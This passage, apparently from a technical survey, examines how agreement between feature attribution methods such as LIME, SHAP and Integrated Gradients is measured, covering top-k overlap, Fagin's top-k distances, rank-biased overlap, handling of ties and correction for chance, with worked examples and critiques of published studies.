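Krishna and colleagues applied their metrics to six methods: LIME, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values by fitting a regression), SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and Gradient × Input (which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value).

In the COMPAS experiment, which used data on 4,937 defendants with seven features each, $k$ was five. For a neural network, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other metrics, partly because the metrics have different scales. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't be below .60. Pairwise rank agreement averages .50 for unrelated rankings, whereas rank correlation averages 0.

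Rank agreement at $k$ is the share of the first $k$ places where both lists have the same feature. It fell as $k$ increased, so the methods matched more often near the top than in the tail, though with only seven features the tail is short.

The gradient-based methods split into two groups. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two groups was poor. This held for all metrics, models and values of $k$. This is probably because the first group measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second multiplies a sensitivity by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. For example, Gradient × Input gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, however steep the gradient.

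Disagreement was stronger on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features allow more possible orders, which makes matches less likely. This is surely part of the reason. Two unrelated orders have one feature in the same place on average, however long the list, so their rank agreement over the full list would average .14 for seven features and .05 for 20. On both datasets, disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, which may mean that complex models are harder to explain consistently.

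Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to identify the topic of news texts and set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below .10 for most pairs of methods. They describe this as disagreement in over 90% of the top features, which is easy to misread. If one method puts a word from outside the other's top 11 first and otherwise ranks the words in the same order, rank agreement is 0, but the two top-11 lists still share ten words. The plain gradient and Gradient × Input, for example, had a feature agreement of .61, or about seven words out of 11. LIME's rank correlation with other methods was between .4 and .6, and KernelSHAP's was between .2 and .4.

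The image results include both the strongest and the weakest agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP, applied to regions of the picture, had a feature agreement of .95 and a rank correlation of .90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, applied to single pixels, had a rank correlation of .001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the size of the features may matter a great deal. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature size, because they used different methods on regions and pixels.

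### Features that appear in only one list

Top-k overlap doesn't depend on the order within the top $k$. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, point out that by this measure two top-ten lists with the same items in opposite orders would be very close. They looked for distances that take order into account and still work when the lists contain different items, as the first pages of results from two search engines do.

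One of their distances extends Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of items that appear in either list and adds up penalties:

- If both lists contain both items, the penalty is 1 when the orders are opposite and 0 otherwise.
- If one list contains both items and the other contains only one, the missing item must rank lower in the second list. The penalty is 1 if the first list has the opposite order, and 0 otherwise.
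- If each list contains a different one of the two items, the lists must order them in opposite ways, so the penalty is 1.
- If one list contains both items and the other contains neither, the second list gives no information about their order. The penalty is then a fixed number $q$ between 0 and 1.

Setting $q = 0$ is optimistic because it assumes that the hidden order agrees. Setting $q = 1/2$ is neutral and gives the average distance over all possible ways to complete the two lists.

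The top three words are "great", "is" and "Rashomon" for A, and "great", "The" and "old" for B. The four pairs that include "great" have no penalty, because both lists put "great" first. The four pairs that combine one of A's other two words with one of B's other two have a penalty of 1 each. The remaining pairs, "is" with "Rashomon" and "The" with "old", have a penalty of $q$ each, so the distance is $4 + 2q$. Two lists with no words in common would have a distance of $9 + 6q$.

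Fagin and colleagues also extend Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item moves between the lists. They place items missing from a list at a fixed position, usually $k + 1$. Another of their measures averages the overlap at every depth from 1 to $k$, so a shared first item counts at each depth.

If we divide each distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1, we can compare all of these on the same two lists of three words:

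| Statistic | Similarity of the top three |
|---|---|
| Jaccard | .20 |
| Agreement at depth 3 | .33 |
| Footrule, missing words at rank 4 | .50 |
| Kendall, $q = 0$ | .56 |
| Kendall, $q = 1/2$ | .58 |
| Average agreement over depths 1 to 3 | .61 |

The lower values come from statistics that weight all three places equally, and the higher ones come from statistics that give extra weight to A and B both ranking "great" first.

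Fagin and colleagues prove that their Kendall and footrule distances are within constant multiples of each other, whatever $k$ is. They conclude that the choice between them hardly matters, which is reasonable for their purpose of designing fast algorithms to merge several lists. But a factor of two can change whether two explanations are judged to agree.

They offer a better criterion for choosing a measure. Two lists with the same items in opposite orders should score about halfway between identical lists and lists with nothing in common. For top-ten lists, reversing the order gives a Kendall distance of 45 out of a possible 100 with $q = 0$, and a footrule distance of 50 out of 110 with missing items placed at rank 11. With $q = 1/2$, the Kendall distance is 45 out of 145, so it treats reversal as a milder disagreement.

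The footrule has another advantage when an auditor compares three or more methods. If missing items are given a fixed position, the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The Kendall version can break this rule, so two methods can both be close to a third and still be farther from each other than those distances suggest. For example, the distance is 1 between the lists (1, 2) and (1, 3) and 2 between (1, 3) and (3, 4), but at least 4 between (1, 2) and (3, 4).

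### A current use on database columns

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* used the footrule to compare four methods on eight prediction tasks from databases of clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events. One method masks each column in turn and records how much the predictions change, and two others estimate SHAP values. The fourth, mask learning, searches for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions.

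Agreement depended more on the type of task than on the type of model. The first three methods mostly agreed closely when the model predicted a quantity, but agreed clearly less when it predicted a category. Mask learning often differed from the rest, probably because it searches for a sufficient set of columns instead of scoring each column's own contribution. The study suggests that masking single columns can often replace the SHAP estimates, since it gave similar rankings and took about a ninth as long as the faster SHAP method.

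For tasks that predict a quantity, the study also reports that agreement grew with $k$. This result needs some caution because the study scales the footrule in a way that can raise the similarity as $k$ grows, even when the distance stays the same. The study places missing columns at the average of the unlisted ranks, $(N + k + 1)/2$ for $N$ columns, and divides the distance by the distance between two lists with nothing in common. For A and B, the distance is 18 at every depth from 4 to 7, but the divisor grows from 28 to 49, so the similarity rises from .36 to .63. At full depth, even two exactly opposite rankings score about .50. Comparing tasks on the same database at the same $k$ avoids this problem.

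A hard cut can also be arbitrary when columns tie. In the study, columns whose scores differ by less than 1% of the score range share an average rank, but if the cut falls within a tie, alphabetical order determines which columns make the list. In one of the Formula 1 tasks, all four methods gave their highest score to a driver's past finishing positions. Mask learning gave several other columns the same score, and this column came fourth among them alphabetically. A comparison of the top three would therefore leave it off mask learning's list.

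### Letting the scores choose k

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) reports that earlier studies fixed $k$ at values from 1 to 11 and rarely examined how the choice affected agreement. No fixed value suits every text. For example, the 11 words that Krishna and colleagues used would cover most of a 15-word sentence and guarantee a feature agreement of at least .64.

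Kamp and colleagues instead choose $k$ separately for each sentence and each method. They select each word whose score is higher than both neighbors' scores and the sentence average, and $k is the number of these peaks. In the *Rashomon* sentence, "great" is the only peak for both A and B if we treat the end of the sentence as a low score. So $k = 1$ for both methods, and they agree perfectly.

They tested this on DistilBERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had marked about four words per example as important. A version of SHAP averaged 4.5 peaks, and Integrated Gradients averaged 7.3. They measured agreement between two methods with a formula equivalent to $(1 + J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity, so two methods with no words in common score .50.

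With a fixed $k$, SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially when $k$ was small. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient × Input agreed least. Choosing $k$ from the scores mainly helped the two gradient methods. The gain over a fixed $k$ of four was at most .02 for any pair, and there was no improvement over a fixed $k$ above five.

Even the small gain may be partly an artefact, because a method that selects more words will share more of them with other methods by chance. In a follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) shuffled each method's scores within a sentence and compared the result with the original. Integrated Gradients had an agreement of .60 with its own shuffled scores, and no more than .59 with any other method. Kamp and colleagues then raised the threshold from the average of all scores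 to the average of the positive ones. This reduced $k$ to between 3.3 and 4.6 on average, and every method then agreed more with the other methods than with its own shuffled scores.

Changing $k$ cannot help when two methods consistently pick different words from the same phrase. The follow-up examined 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships". The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them, and in nearly half of those cases Gradient × Input selected the determiner. The methods disagree about the word, though a reader might say that both point to the same phrase.

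Counting phrases instead of words raised average agreement from .61 to .69. Kamp and colleagues see this as a real improvement, because random selections gave .54 for words and .57 for phrases. But they calculated those random values for a fixed $k$ of four, and the procedure with the original threshold selects more than four words. The shuffled scores, which are a fairer comparison, average about .58 for words and .66 for phrases. Agreement exceeds these scores by about .03 in both cases, so the higher agreement on phrases may only reflect that phrases are easier to match.

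The procedure also requires features that come in a meaningful sequence. Database columns and training documents have no natural neighbours, so they have no peaks. If two adjacent words both matter, at most one can be a peak. An auditor who wants to know about the film title gets no answer, because "Rashomon" isn't a peak for either method.

### High overlap with almost no correlation

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) report both top-k overlap and full-list correlation. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, then ranked the measurements with attention rollout and GradientExplainer. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each measurement contributes to the flow of attention through the network. GradientExplainer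 uses gradients to approximate SHAP values. The two methods' top six measurements had an average overlap of .50 to .78, depending on the number of layers, but the Spearman correlation between the full rankings was close to zero.

The two results are compatible, and Biccari and colleagues say that the results describe different aspects of the same rankings. As with Kendall's tau, the top six variables have little influence on the correlation when the tail is long. If both methods had put the same six variables first in the same order and ranked the other 66 in unrelated orders, Spearman's rho would average only 0.23. With 18 variables in total instead of 72, it would average 0.70.

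The disagreement over the other variables seems to be more than noise. When Biccari and colleagues retrained the models with different random seeds, the rollout rankings correlated with one another at roughly 0.65 to 0.80, and the GradientExplainer rankings were even more stable. Each method largely reproduces its own order, but the two orders differ. This is unsurprising, since rollout follows only attention and leaves out much of the network's computation. Biccari and colleagues don't regard it as a faithful explanation of the predictions.

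They also ranked the variables by how much each contributes to the variation in the data, which doesn't involve the model. This ranking still shared about two of its top six variables with GradientExplainer's ranking, so an overlap of .33 can arise even when one ranking contains no information about what the model relied on.

Biccari and colleagues warn that their overlap results are sensitive to the choice to compare the top six variables. In a single training run, one variable crossing that cutoff changes the overlap by .17, and they averaged over only three runs for each number of layers.

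## Rank-biased overlap and rankings that are only partly known

Agreement measured at a single depth depends on the depth chosen. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids this choice by averaging agreement over every depth, with less weight on the deeper ones. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced RBO for comparing search engines, and researchers have since applied it to attributions.

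### Search results and attributions

Two search engines that answer the same query draw on different collections, so each list contains pages that the other lacks. Each engine also returns only a small part of its ranking, and most people read only the first few results. Webber and colleagues call such rankings indefinite, and they set three requirements for a measure of similarity between them:

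- It has to work when some items appear in only one list.
- Differences near the top have to count more than differences lower down.
- Looking deeper should only narrow the result, so that the score already secured never falls and the highest score still possible never rises.

They found no existing measure that met all three requirements. Top-k overlap fails the last one. In the *Rashomon* example, agreement between methods A and B is 1 at depth 1, .25 at depth 4 and 1 again at depth 7, so the value at one depth puts no useful limit on the value at another. In *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures*, Tan and Clarke (2014) connect this requirement to how people search. Users may stop reading at any point, so a measure "should not arbitrarily assign a cutoff depth", a phrase they quote from Webber and colleagues.

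Attributions often have the same properties. On a film review of 179 tokens, LIME might return ten words while SHAP scores all 179. The lists being compared can also come from different texts. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, searched for small changes of wording that alter LIME's explanation of a classifier's prediction without changing the prediction. In one description of a patient's symptoms, they replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently", and the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh. A replaced word can't appear in the new explanation, so the two lists rarely contain exactly the same items.

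Top-weighting also suits most readers of attributions. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), a later study of LIME on text, justifies it on the grounds that many users care only about the top few features. Top-weighting doesn't suit an auditor interested in one particular feature, such as the film title, wherever it ranks.

When two methods score all 20 features of a loan applicant, they produce short, complete rankings of the same items. An agreement measure for these rankings only needs to give more weight to the top ranks, which tau-AP and Vigna's coefficient already do. RBO was not designed for such lists and behaves strangely on them.

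Burger and colleagues rated six measures against their own requirements and concluded that only RBO met them all. One requirement was that a measure should take account of the features' scores as well as their ranks. RBO does not meet it, because it gives each rank a fixed weight and never uses the scores. If A's score for "Rashomon" rose from .05 to .25, the word would move from third place to second, but RBO between A and B would not change, because B has neither "Rashomon" nor "is" in its top three.

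They also compared searches guided by different measures. By their metric, the search guided by RBO moved the top features 22% more than the one guided by the ordinary distance between scores. But they judged success by changes among the top features, which favored a search guided by a top-weighted measure.

### The weights

If $A_d$ is the agreement at depth $d$, then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

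The persistence $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. RBO is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common.

The weights describe an imagined reader who goes down both lists together. After each rank, the reader continues to the next with probability $p$ and stops with probability $1-p$. Stopping at depth $d$ requires continuing $d-1$ times and then stopping, so its probability is $(1-p)p^{d-1}$, which is the weight on the agreement at depth $d$. RBO is therefore the expected agreement at the depth where the reader stops. The average stopping depth is $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 for $p = 0.5$ and 10 for $p = 0.9$.

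The weight on a depth is not the same as the weight on a rank, because an item in first place counts towards the agreement at every depth. At depth 20, for example, the first ten ranks account for half of the places. To get the total weight of the first $d$ ranks, we take all the weight on depths 1 to $d$, which is $1 - p^d$, and add the fraction $d/j$ of the weight on each deeper depth $j$. The sum is

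$$W(d) = 1 - p^d + \frac{1-p}{p}\, d \left[\ln\frac{1}{1-p} - \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{p^i}{i}\right].$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $d = 10$, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight. Depths one to ten contribute .651, and greater depths contribute .204 because their longer prefixes also include the first ten ranks.

| $p$ | Average stopping depth | Weight of first rank | Weight of first five | Weight of first ten |
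|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | .69 | .99 | over .99 |
| 0.8 | 5 | .40 | .86 | .97 |
| 0.9 | 10 | .26 | .67 | .86 |
| 0.95 | 20 | .16 | .48 | .67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | .05 | .17 | .27 |

Because the weights add up to one however long the lists are, a long tail can't dominate the score as it does with Kendall's tau. When two methods rank the same ten words first in the same order but order the rest of a long text's words in unrelated ways, tau is close to zero, while RBO at $p = 0.9$ is at least 0.86. The drawback is that even a complete conflict below tenth place can lower the score by no more than 0.14.

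### Choosing the persistence

The parameter $p$ expresses how deep the comparison should look, so it has no correct value. A researcher interested mainly in the top five features, for example, can turn that depth into a value of $p$ in several ways described in the literature.

The simplest approach is to set the average stopping depth to five, which gives $p = 0.8$. Burger and colleagues instead chose $p$ by how much of the weight they wanted on the top features: 90% on the top five words for film reviews, 95% on the top three for descriptions of symptoms, and 95% on the top two for very short texts. By the formula above, these targets give $p$ values of about 0.76, 0.51 and 0.35.

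Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, chose $p$ by matching RBO to NDCG, a standard measure of search quality computed from only the first $k$ results. They scored search systems by RBO with an ideal ranking and looked for the $p$ that ordered the systems most like NDCG did. The best values of $p$ they found were 0.80 for $k = 3$, 0.85 for $k = 5$, 0.90 for $k = 10$ and 0.95 for $k = 20$. They tuned these by hand, trying four or five values for each depth, but on new data Kendall's tau between the two orderings of systems was above 0.9 every time.

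So a researcher interested in the top five could choose a $p$ of 0.76, 0.80 or 0.85, and the share of weight on the top five would fall from 90% at 0.76 to 79% at 0.85. Readers therefore need to know the value of $p$, not only that RBO "focuses on the top five".

Software defaults are a worse guide to choosing $p$. *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, a documentation page for the search toolkit PyTerrier, lists a default of $p = 0.99$. At that value, RBO's imagined reader stops at rank 100 on average, which suits rankings of a thousand documents but is far past the end of a table with 20 features.

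### Bounds, residual and extrapolation

The definition sums over infinitely many depths, but in practice we know only the beginning of each list. Webber and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound, an upper bound and a single estimate between them.

Suppose A and B each report only their top three words, which are "great", "is" and "Rashomon" for A and "great", "The" and "old" for B. The agreements at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At $p = 0.9$, the weights of these depths are .100, .090 and .081, so the visible part of the lists contributes .172. The remaining weight of .729 is on depths beyond 3, where the rankings are unknown.

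The lower bound is the score if the unseen parts add no further matches. "Great" is still in both lists, so the agreement is 1/4 at depth 4, 1/5 at depth 5 and so on. These contributions add up to .084, which makes the lower bound .26.

The upper bound is the score the lists would get if the rest of their words agreed as much as possible. A's next two words would be "The" and "old", and B's would be "is" and "Rashomon". The lists would then share three of four words at depth 4 and all five at depth 5, and would agree completely from there on. This adds .711, for an upper bound of .88.

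The difference between the bounds, .63, is the residual, which measures how much the unseen ranks could still change the score. At $p = 0.5$ the same lists have bounds of .69 and .78, so the residual is only .08.

The extrapolated value assumes that the agreement at the last visible depth stays the same at all greater depths. Here that agreement is 1/3, so the estimate is $.172 + .729/3$, or about .42. At $p = 0.5$ it is .71. Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that researchers who report a single RBO usually report this value.

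If the methods report more words, the bounds move closer together:

| Words reported by each method | Bounds, $p = 0.5$ | Extrapolated | Bounds, $p = 0.9$ | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .69 to 1.00 | 1.00 | .26 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | .69 to .78 | .71 | .26 to .88 | .42 |
| 5 | .71 to .73 | .72 | .39 to .81 | .58 |
| 7 | .73 to .73 | .73 | .58 to .81 | .81 |

The last row treats the seven words as the start of longer lists. As Webber and colleagues required, the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises as the reports get longer. The extrapolated value can move in either direction. At $p = 0.9$, it drops from 1.00 to .42 and then climbs back to .81, though only the length of the methods' reports has changed.

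None of these values contains any information about the tail. The lower bound assumes that the methods have nothing more in common there, the upper bound assumes that they have everything in common, and the extrapolated value assumes that agreement continues at its level at the last observed rank. Only the residual shows how much these assumptions matter. For two top-ten lists at $p = 0.9$, it ranges from .14, if the lists share all ten words, to .25, if they share none. If such lists give an extrapolated RBO of .60, the true value could therefore easily be on the other side of a threshold such as .50 or .70.

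The assumption of constant agreement is also doubtful for attributions. Two methods that score every word of the same text must reach an agreement of 1 by the last word, so a low agreement at the last visible depth has to rise eventually. Yordanov's bachelor's thesis, *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement* (2024), raises the general problem that agreement may be low in the visible part and then rise towards 1. The problem is worst when the visible lists are short and $p$ is close to 1. Yordanov tried three replacements on 5,000 pairs of simulated rankings, each with 2,000 items. One reused the agreement assumed at the previous depth, and the others fitted curves to the visible agreements. The simple methods hardly captured the trends in the visible part, while the more flexible ones followed them too closely, and Yordanov concluded that a compromise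 was still needed.

When the lists have different lengths, as with LIME and SHAP, the calculation extrapolates twice. If A reports all seven words and B only three, B's "old" and "The" count as matches when they appear sixth and seventh in A's list. For depths 4 to 7, the calculation also treats each of B's missing words as a match with probability 1/3, the agreement at depth 3. This gives an assumed agreement of .62 at depth 7, which the calculation then uses for all greater depths. At $p = 0.9$ the result is .58, compared with .42 when both methods report three words and .81 when both report seven.

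Some studies avoid extrapolation, but this can make scores too low. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) measured how much the sources cited by four AI search engines changed from one day to the next. They used $p = 0.9$, stopped the sum at the end of the shorter list and counted all deeper agreement as zero. They acknowledge that two identical lists of five sources then score only .41. This is a valid lower bound, but it is looser than necessary because the five shared sources remain shared at every greater depth. Counting them there gives the tightest lower bound, .67.

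Schulte and colleagues report an average RBO between .21 and .26, against a Jaccard similarity of .34 to .42, and infer that the order of the sources changed as well as the sources themselves. The order may have changed, but the lower RBO is not evidence of it, because their version of RBO would be well below the Jaccard similarity even for short lists in identical order.

### Why a deeper look can raise the score

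With all seven words in both lists, the agreements are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 3/5, 5/6 and 1. There are no words after the seventh, so the calculation treats the agreement as 1 at every later depth. RBO is .73 at $p = 0.5$ and .81 at $p = 0.9$.

Measured agreement rises when lower ranks get more weight, even though A and B agree only about "great" and order everything else in opposite ways. This happens because of the forced overlap near the end of a complete list, which also made top-k agreement rise after depth 4.

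| $p$ | Weight on depth 7 and beyond | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | under .01 | .84 |
| 0.5 | .02 | .73 |
| 0.7 | .12 | .68 |
| 0.9 | .53 | .81 |
| 0.95 | .74 | .89 |

As $p$ rises from a low value, RBO first falls because more of the weight moves past "great" to the reversed words. It then rises because more of the weight lies at or beyond the end of the sentence, where the agreement must be 1. At $p = 0.9$, those depths contribute .53 of the total of .81.

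The score of .81 is the lowest possible for these seven words once the top three in each list are fixed, because no other arrangement of the remaining words would produce less overlap at any depth. Anyone who knew that both methods had scored the same seven words could therefore have ruled out the value of .42 extrapolated from the top three.

Real explanations can show the same dip and recovery. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, changed two words in a short description of heartburn and compared LIME's explanations before and after. "Heartburn" stayed first, "choking" moved from fourth to second and "eat" from second to fourth. RBO was .75 at $p = 0.5$, .69 at $p = 0.7$ and .74 at $p = 0.9$. The lists shared most of their words (Jaccard similarity .72), so the recovery at $p = 0.9$ probably reflects forced overlap too.

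On the same pair, a measure that Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau gave a similarity of only .10. The formula they print counts the positions where the two lists have different words, so it is much harsher than the usual coefficient. A single new word near the top can shift every word below it. Burger and colleagues concluded that some measures are so sensitive that they make LIME look less stable than it is. That seems right for this measure, but it shouldn't count against the ordinary tau.

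A partial remedy for short lists is to stop the sum at the last item and rescale the weights to add up to one. For the seven words, this gives .73 at $p = 0.5$ and .64 at $p = 0.9$. It removes the depths after the end of the sentence, but not the forced overlap just before it. A small $p$ works better, provided the researcher is interested in only the first few ranks. With PyTerrier's default of 0.99, depth 20 and everything beyond it carry 83% of the weight, so any two rankings of the same 20 features score at least .83, which makes good agreement hard to distinguish from bad.

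### Ties in the tail

Many attribution methods give a large number of features a score of zero. LIME does so whenever a text has more than $K$ words. The words in the tail are then all tied, and the definition of agreement at depth $d$ no longer works as it stands, because the scores don't determine which of the tied words are in the first $d$ places.

Treating the zero-scored words as tied preserves the information that they rank below the $K$ words LIME kept. Another option is to treat them as unseen and use the bounds, but this loses that information.

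A tie can mean two things. It can mean that the items really are equal, or that they have an order which the scores don't reveal. Corsi and Urbano show that the choice matters for RBO, and they work out three variants:

- RBO-w follows the original proposal by Webber and colleagues and takes tied items to be equal. All of them occupy the highest place in their group, so a set of "the first two" may contain seven words. Agreement is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined size of the two sets.
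- RBO-a takes a tie to mean that the order is unknown. It averages the agreement over every possible way of ordering the tied items, which is what one would get on average by breaking the ties at random.
- RBO-b also takes the order to be unknown, but corrects for the information that the ties remove. A ranking compared with itself then scores 1, however many ties it contains.

RBO-a doesn't require anyone to list all the possible orders. If a tied group occupies places $t$ to $b$, each of its items is in the first $d$ places in a fraction $c = (d-t+1)/(b-t+1)$ of the orders, for any $d$ from $t$ to $b$. An item that is certainly in the first $d$ places has $c = 1$, and one that is certainly below them has $c = 0$. Writing $c_A$ and $c_B$ for an item's fractions in the two lists, the agreements are

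$$A_d^{a} = \frac{1}{d}\sum c_A c_B, \qquad A_d^{b} = \frac{\sum c_A c_B}{\sqrt{\sum c_A^2}\,\sqrt{\sum c_B^2}},$$

where the sums run over all items.

Suppose an auditor again sets scores below .10 to zero, so that "great" is first and the other six words tie for places 2 to 7. At depth 3, two of those six places are inside the cut, so each tied word has $c = 1/3$. If both lists have the tie, the sum is $1 + 6 \times 1/9$, and RBO-a's agreement is $1.67/3$, or .56. RBO-b's is 1, because the two lists contain exactly the same information. At $p = 0.5$, the variants give:

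| | RBO-w | RBO-a | RBO-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods tie the six words | 1 | .81 | 1 |
| Only one method ties them | .79 | .81 | .89 |

Without the tie, RBO was .73. RBO-a is the same in both rows because, on average, an unknown order matches a known order as well as it matches another unknown order.

Many programs sort tied items by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order. Corsi and Urbano warn against this because it puts tied items in the same order in both lists, which inflates the score. In the example, sorting the six tied words alphabetically in both lists would produce a perfect score of 1, even if the researcher regards their order as unknown.

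Corsi and Urbano tested how much the treatment of ties matters in practice by comparing 12,750 pairs of document rankings from the TREC Web track, a yearly evaluation of search systems. Ties occurred in 9,256 of these pairs. Scores from the tie-aware variants differed from those of ordinary RBO after breaking ties by more than 0.1 in about 4% of comparisons and by between 0.01 and 0.1 in another 8%. The average difference was at most 0.02, but the largest was 1, the full range of the measure.

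They also simulated 100,000 pairs of rankings in which 54% of the items were tied on average. The treatment of ties changed the score by more than .01 in about 70% of comparisons. At $p = 0.9$, the difference between RBO-b and ordinary RBO with randomly broken ties averaged .06 and exceeded .1 in a fifth of the pairs.

Attributions have many ties, as the simulated rankings did, but the simulation scattered its ties over the whole list, whereas zero scores collect at the bottom. Corsi and Urbano found that ties have little effect unless they are near the top. If LIME keeps ten words and $p$ is 0.5, the tied tail carries almost no weight, so any variant will do. If LIME keeps only two or three words, or if $p$ is 0.9, the researcher has to decide what a zero means.

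The appropriate variant of RBO depends on the interpretability method. When LIME drops a word because it has reached its limit of $K$, the word may still have had some influence, so its place in the order is unknown and RBO-a or RBO-b is appropriate. Gradient × Input gives a score of zero to every feature whose value is zero, so those features are equal by the method's own definition and RBO-w is appropriate. Comparing the two methods would mix both kinds of tie, and none of the three variants allows for that.

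### Testing whether the persistence matters

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) applied RBO to language models that answer questions using documents in their prompt. Context attribution scores each segment of those documents by how much it contributed to the answer. Trinh and colleagues asked whether the scores change once the model has learned some of the same information in training.

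They built contexts of six segments for 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Three segments came from documents on which they later fine-tuned the model, and three from documents they kept out of the fine-tuning. They ranked the segments with each of four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning, and calculated RBO between the two rankings. They did this for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and for Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion.

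At $p = 0.5$, the scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. TracLLM was best at finding segments the original model needed to answer correctly, but its rankings were among the least stable, with scores of 0.34 to 0.37. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the attribution rankings depend on the model's existing knowledge as well as on the context.

They then repeated the calculation with $p = 0.8$, which raises the average stopping depth from two segments to five. The scores changed, but the comparison between methods stayed largely the same. Few studies that apply RBO to attributions report this useful check. It shows that the comparison doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but the two results aren't independent evidence because both summarise the same six agreements.

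It is less clear whether the low scores count against the attribution methods. Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank the segments the same way before and after fine-tuning, since a segment that supports the answer still supports it once the model has learned its contents. But fine-tuning produces a different model, which may rely less on a segment whose contents it now knows, and a method that measures reliance should reflect that change. The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, since two unrelated rankings of six segments would score about 0.33 on average at $p = 0.5$, almost the same as TracLLM's lowest score.

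## Chance, noise and what counts as high agreement

An agreement score such as TracLLM's means little unless we know the chance level, which is the average score of unrelated rankings. We also need to compare it with the score a method gets against itself when rerun with another random seed, because we can't expect a different method to reproduce a ranking that the original method can't reproduce.

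### What unrelated rankings score

Suppose two methods put the same $n$ items in unrelated orders. An item in the first $d$ places of one list has probability $d/n$ of being in the first $d$ places of the other, so the expected agreement at depth $d$ is $d/n$.

For the seven words about *Rashomon*, the chance level is .14 at depth 1, .43 at depth 3 and .57 at depth 4. Methods A and B score 1, .33 and .25 at those depths. Their agreement is well above chance on the first word and below chance from depth 3 to depth 6. It rises to .60 at depth 5 and .83 at depth 6, but the chance level at those depths is .71 and .86.

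RBO is a weighted average of these agreements. Putting $d/n$ in for every depth up to $n$, and 1 for every greater depth, gives the chance level

$$E = \frac{1 - p^n}{n(1-p)}.$$

When the list is long, $E$ is close to the average stopping depth divided by the number of items. Search engines rank millions of pages, so their chance level is practically zero and needs no correction. Attribution lists are often short enough that the chance level matters a great deal.

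| Number of items | Chance, $p = 0.5$ | Exact reversal, $p = 0.5$ | Chance, $p = 0.9$ | Exact reversal, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | .28 | .06 | .75 | .64 |
| 20 | .10 | .00 | .44 | .25 |
| 179 | .01 | .00 | .06 | .00 |

The reversal columns show the lowest possible scores. *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (Petković, Škrlj and colleagues, 2020) proves that no pair of complete rankings has a lower Jaccard similarity at any depth than a ranking and its reverse. The same holds for RBO, because it rises with the overlap at each depth.

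A and B score .81 at $p = 0.9$, close to the chance level of .75, and .73 at $p = 0.5$, far above the chance level of .28. With PyTerrier's default of $p = 0.99$, unrelated rankings of 20 features average .91, which someone unaware of the chance level would probably report as excellent agreement.

The average alone can still mislead, because unrelated rankings sometimes agree by luck. At $p = 0.5$, any two rankings of seven words with the same first word score at least .73, and unrelated rankings have the same first word one time in seven. Of all 5,040 possible orders, 14% score at least as high as A and B at $p = 0.5$, and 18% do at $p = 0.9$. A negative Kendall's tau is no more decisive, since 12% of unrelated pairs have a tau of −0.43 or lower. One seven-word sentence is therefore not enough to tell whether two methods are related, but an average over several hundred sentences could be,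 because luck mostly cancels out.

### Correcting for chance

A simple correction rescales a score $S$ so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$S' = \frac{S - E}{1 - E}.$$

This turns the .81 into .25 and the .73 into .62. At a single depth $k$, where $E = k/n$, the same formula gives the index Kuncheva proposed in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* for comparing the feature sets that repeated runs of a selection procedure return. Petković and colleagues say a similarity score should correct for chance, and of the 13 scores they compare, they list six that don't, including the Jaccard similarity. For search evaluation, *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation* (2022) similarly argues for comparing a system's score with the expected score of a random ranking as well as with the best possible score.

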